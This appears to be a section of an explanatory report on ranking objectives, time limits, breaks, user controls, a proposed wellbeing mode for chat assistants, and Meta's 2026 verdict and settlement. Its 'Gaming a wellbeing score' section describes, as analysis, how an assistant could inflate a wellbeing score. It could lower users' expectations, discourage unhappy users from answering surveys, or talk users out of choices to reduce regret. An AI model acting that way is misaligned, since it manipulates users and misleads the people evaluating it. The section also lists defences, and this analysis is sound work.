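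When exposure to harmful videos is uneven, limiting the average has a different effect from limiting exposure among the most exposed users. Suppose 95 of 100 users see one harmful video a week and the other five see 40 each. Removing one video from each of the 95 lowers the average by 0.95. Cutting the other five from 40 videos to 21 lowers it by the same amount and probably does far more good. A limit on the average treats the two changes as equal, while a limit on the most exposed users counts only the second. Both limits depend on which videos are labeled harmful, so neither will help a user with an eating disorder if the classifier labels diet videos harmless.

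Time limits restrict how long people can use a ranked feed without changing how it is ranked. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit in which US states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, which Meta denied. Under the terms in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. They need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit.

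Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, called the settlement a significant milestone but compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he argues that the apps' recommendations can themselves be addictive and leave teenagers craving more when the time is up.

The model of impulse and judgment by Kleinberg and colleagues supports his point. In one of the feeds described earlier, the user wanted five items on average, watched three more on impulse, and got no net benefit. If the app stops her after N items, the same assumptions give

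net utility = 12 × (0.8ᴺ − 0.75ᴺ)

The best limit is four items, which gives her 1.12. Making the feed less moreish, with no limit, would give her 3. The limit helps her less because it also stops her in sessions when she still wants more, and she may already be watching on impulse before she reaches it.

A time limit can also leave out some of the use that an engagement objective rewards. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026), messaging and long-form video do not count towards the two hours. A recommender rewarded for total time would therefore get more reward by steering teenagers towards long-form video.

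The best evidence for time limits comes from the smartphone experiment described earlier, but its participants set their own limits. Teenagers may respond differently to a limit someone else imposes. Meta has up to six months to introduce the night block, so it will take time to find out whether they do.

### Suggested breaks

A system can also interrupt the user and leave the decision to her, as the one by Saig and Rosenfeld does to raise long-term use. Each time the user asks for another item, the system suggests a break with probability p instead. In their model, the long-run rate of use is

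(γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β) × 1/(1 − p)]

Here α is how quickly the habit of using the app fades, and β is how strongly good recommendations strengthen it. γ/δ is the ratio of how fast interest recovers to how fast use exhausts it. The rate is highest at p = 1 − 2α/β, or at zero if that number is negative.

| α/β | Best share of breaks | Rate without breaks | Rate with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
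| 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 | none | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rates are in units of γ/δ. The system suggests the most breaks to the users whom recommendations affect most strongly, because their interest runs out fastest. This corrects a fault in objectives based only on the next click.

In simulations based on film ratings from MovieLens, learned break schedules raised long-term engagement by 5.98%. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.74%, but only when Saig and Rosenfeld chose the threshold with hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, breaks reduced engagement. The simulation used the same basic theory of user interest as the method, and it did not measure wellbeing. Saig and Rosenfeld regard long-term engagement and wellbeing as closely connected, but nothing in their system would prompt a break for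 a user who is losing sleep but remains interested.

Breaks meant to reduce use face a different problem because people may not accept them. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature nudged teenagers to close the app, but the states said that very few used it, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Under the settlement, teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, whether or not they asked for it. If a prompt makes a user notice that she is watching on impulse, it lowers moreishness, and the model predicts that she will benefit. If she learns to dismiss it unread, nothing changes. Meta could find out which happens by randomly varying the interval.

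### Controls and defaults

User controls let people change the ranking themselves, for example by muting a word, asking to see less of something or choosing a chronological feed. A control can filter posts out or add a large negative term to their scores. A user can use controls to correct the system's mistakes about her. She can also set them to suit her plans for the day, before she is tempted to abandon those plans.

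Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Making controls easier to find increased their use, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

An internal Meta document from 2021 suggests that people who leave a setting unchanged may not be satisfied with it. Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. If the two groups were alike, about 65% wanted to see the counts enough to switch them back on, and under 1% wanted to hide them enough to look for the setting. The company made the choice for the other 34% or so, who accepted whichever default they were given, and neither figure shows what they would have preferred.

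Meta's settlement with the states hides like counts and limits time by default, but teenagers or their parents must choose the non-personalised feed and turn off autoplay. The changes that affect ranking most therefore depend on somebody finding a setting. If teenagers used these settings as rarely as people hid like counts in 2021, more than 99% would keep the personalised feed. Meta has agreed to remind them of the option periodically, but even a tenfold increase in use would mean only about 7% chose the non-personalised feed.

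User controls can improve the feed even for people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on the rare occasions when someone closed a post with the X in its corner, then used the model's predictions of dislike to rank everyone's posts. The share of posts that users said helped them to understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. However, people may use controls against each other, for example by organising to report an opponent's posts. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or by giving less weight to users they trust less.

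### An optional wellbeing mode for chat assistants

Developers of chat assistants can make similar versions of most of these changes by surveying users, training on quality ratings, adding break reminders and providing settings. Anderson and colleagues think this is not enough for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions. They want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode whose training objective is the user's long-term wellbeing. The ordinary assistant would remain available for everything else.

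The user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If she wants help with an angry message to her sister, the concierge writes it and the collaborator asks what she hopes it will achieve. The coach says she may regret sending it tonight and uses the goals she has described to explain why. She can overrule the assistant or change its role at any time.

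Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train towards later outcomes. The one that requires the fewest resources is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. These scores are proxies too, and researchers would have to check them against outcomes. For example, an assistant trained to help users live with ambiguity might leave open a question that has an answer, such as whether to see a doctor about a lump.

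A more demanding method is to train a model to forecast the outcome from an unfinished conversation. Suppose the model forecasts a 50% chance that the user will be glad of her decision, one reply lowers this to 40%, and the next raises it to 60%. Training can credit the two replies with −0.1 and +0.2. The credits always add up to the last forecast minus the first, so the assistant gains nothing by upsetting her and then consoling her. This technique, known as potential-based shaping, spreads a late reward over earlier replies without changing which behaviour is best, but somebody still has to decide which outcome to forecast.

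The most resource-intensive method compares whole conversations and favours those that left users with less regret or greater clarity, which requires collecting outcomes over weeks or months.

Under the proposal, developers would set separate targets for wellbeing, helpfulness, truthfulness and emotional support, and would limit unjustified agreement and manipulation. The assistant would also watch for patterns over many conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and could slow down or ask the user whether she wanted it to take a different role.

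The position paper reports no trial of such a mode. It claims that changes to the product are not enough on their own, because a model trained for approval will keep counteracting them. The trials of flattery and warmth described earlier cast some doubt on this, because instructions or steering alone changed the assistants' behaviour for weeks. A company could start with a coach role built from instructions, test it on users, and retrain the model only if that failed.

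### Paternalism

A coach that pushes back for the user's own good could be accused of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues compare it to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who refuses a child candy. The parent is a poor comparison because a child has not agreed to be refused. An adult chooses a therapist or mentor and can leave, and the proposal relies on the same kind of consent.

The proposal answers the charge by making the mode optional and reversible, and by requiring the assistant to give reasons. Making the mode optional weakens it, because few people change settings and those who would gain most from a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between assistants, just over half picked the sycophantic one. Making the wellbeing mode the default would reach more people but impose a view of wellbeing on those who never chose it. A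 company could instead ask users to pick a role the first time they bring up a personal problem, though Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that labels and framing would still steer users' choices.

The other difficulty is that if users can switch off coach mode instantly, it protects them least when they are most tempted. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, could turn off coach mode and order the burger. A delay would help, for example if leaving coach mode took effect the next morning, because she would keep control over the rules but could not change them on impulse. Some users will want to bind themselves this way and others will hate it, which is a good reason to let each user set the length of the delay.

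Meta lets parents decide whether to lift its time limits, and that control is easier to justify over a 14-year-old than over an adult. The Korea Times reports that adults can adopt versions of some controls, such as daily time reminders, but cannot opt into the full set that teenagers get. That looks like a missed opportunity, since a strict limit isn't paternalistic when an adult asks for it.

### Late and noisy results

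Outcomes measured weeks later make poor training data because so many other things affect them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain-spoken assistant raises users' wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations compared with a flattering one. If a developer picks one user of each version at random and asks both to rate their wellbeing a month later, the user of the plain-spoken version will have the higher score only 51.4% of the time. The developer would need about 9,900 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering version's replies, about 800 comparisons are enough to detect that preference.

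Combining the two signals solves the problem only if the weights allow for the noise. Under the formula RLHF uses to turn choices into rewards, the follow-up results give the plain version an advantage of 0.06, while the raters give the flattering version an advantage of 0.20. With equal weights, training would still favour flattery. The follow-ups would need about 3.6 times the weight of the ratings just to cancel the flattering version's advantage.

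These figures concern a choice between two finished versions of an assistant. Identifying which replies helped is much harder, because a user might receive 300 replies in a month and give one answer at the end. For now, developers could get more from follow-ups by using them to choose between finished versions, as they do in a launch test. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using them for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

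They accept that following up with people risks their privacy, and want follow-up to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. This conflicts with the numbers above, since voluntary surveys get fewer answers and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Gaming a wellbeing score

A wellbeing score that works well as a test may stop working once a system is trained to raise it. An assistant could raise the score by changing what people say about their lives without improving those lives. For example, it could encourage a user to expect less from her marriage, and she might then report being more satisfied. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, but here the assistant causes the adaptation.

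An assistant could also affect who answers the survey. Suppose that 60 of 100 users are doing better after a month and 40 are doing worse. If everyone replies, 60% report an improvement. If the assistant discourages 30 of the unhappy users from replying, the figure rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%.

Another weakness of regret measures is that people who attempt less may have less to regret. An assistant trained to minimise regret might talk users out of changing jobs or moving abroad. Similarly, after Williams and colleagues filtered their training data, the booking assistant began talking users out of booking.

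Companies can make such tricks harder by comparing randomly assigned groups to see whether one answers the survey less often, and by having an outside body ask the questions. They can also keep one measure, such as how often users see their friends, out of training. If reported satisfaction rises while the reserved measure stays flat or falls, the assistant may have learned to influence the answers. The reserved measure becomes less useful if the company keeps choosing versions that happen to do well on it, so it would need replacing from time to time.

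### When the company gains

A company that earns money from advertising gains from a better objective if people use the product more in total before they leave for good. Suppose a user watches two hours a day and has a 20% chance of leaving each year. On average, she stays five years and watches about 3,650 hours. If a healthier feed cuts her viewing to an hour and a half a day, she must stay 6.7 years on average to watch as much, so her yearly chance of leaving has to fall to 15%. In general, the company loses unless the chance of leaving falls by at least the same percentage as daily use.

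Improvements in quality can pass this test, because in time users may watch more and stay longer. Even then, the company has to accept an early loss. If a change lowers watch time by 0.5% for ten weeks and then raises it by 0.1%, the company needs another fifty weeks to break even. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's figures has good reason to reject it.

Maximising retention doesn't serve users who would be better off using the product much less, or not at all. People who accepted payment to leave Facebook felt slightly better on average, but a company that maximises retention would count their departure as a loss. It would also count a loss when a lonely user starts calling her friends again and no longer needs a chatbot for company.

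Subscriptions weaken this conflict, since a subscriber who halves her use pays the same and costs less to serve. But the company still loses her if she cancels because she no longer needs the product. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by use and setting retention targets both reward further conversation, even when less would be better for the user. These incentives remain even though the large AI laboratories say they aim for users' long-term benefit.

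Competition makes it harder for one company to change alone. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. This argument is partly self-serving but plausible. A limit on every platform would avoid this problem. It might also help with the collective trap that the experiments with college students revealed, because a teenager misses less by being offline when her friends are offline too.

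### The 2026 verdict and settlement

The law can change these incentives by making companies pay for harm. On 25 March 2026, a divided Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and running their platforms, and that they knew of possible harm to minors but did not adequately warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded a 20-year-old woman named Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

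Kaley, the plaintiff, used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Despite the title, this was a civil case, and the jury found the companies liable, not guilty. Her lawyers showed the jury an internal Meta document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. This was an excellent result for retention, but it helped make the case against Meta.

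A US legal provision known as Section 230 protects internet companies from most claims over what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies repeatedly objected during the trial when questions came close to content. The lawyers' approach may put more pressure on companies to remove autoplay than to change a ranking formula, because the formula's effects are hard to separate from the posts it selects.

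The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. The verdict is consistent with the very small average effects in experiments, but it doesn't show how many other people the platforms have harmed.

On 9 June, a judge rejected Meta and Google's attempt to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube also planned to appeal. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

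Meta's share of the damages is $4.2 million. WYSO puts the company's recent profit at about $16 billion a quarter, so Meta earns $4.2 million in just over half an hour. The financial threat comes from the thousands of similar lawsuits. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion.

Meta says it will pay about $18 billion over ten years under its August settlement with the states, with about $5.3 billion of that depending on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. WYSO describes the conditional payments as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm to Meta. The payments also give the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. A federal judge approved the settlement within hours.

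A second trial in Los Angeles, over claims by two other young people, ended before opening statements when Snap settled in early November. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Researchers lose evidence as a result. For example, outsiders know how many people hid like counts because the figure was in a Meta document quoted in a court case.

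The August settlement may provide early evidence of whether its limits improve teenagers' lives or only reduce the time they spend on two apps. Meta must submit to an independent auditor and share data from consenting users with a new research foundation that will study teenagers' wellbeing. The protections apply only in participating states, and Meta's list includes neither Florida nor New Mexico. Researchers could ask teenagers in those two states and in neighbouring states the same questions before and after the limits take effect, though differences in state law would complicate the comparison.
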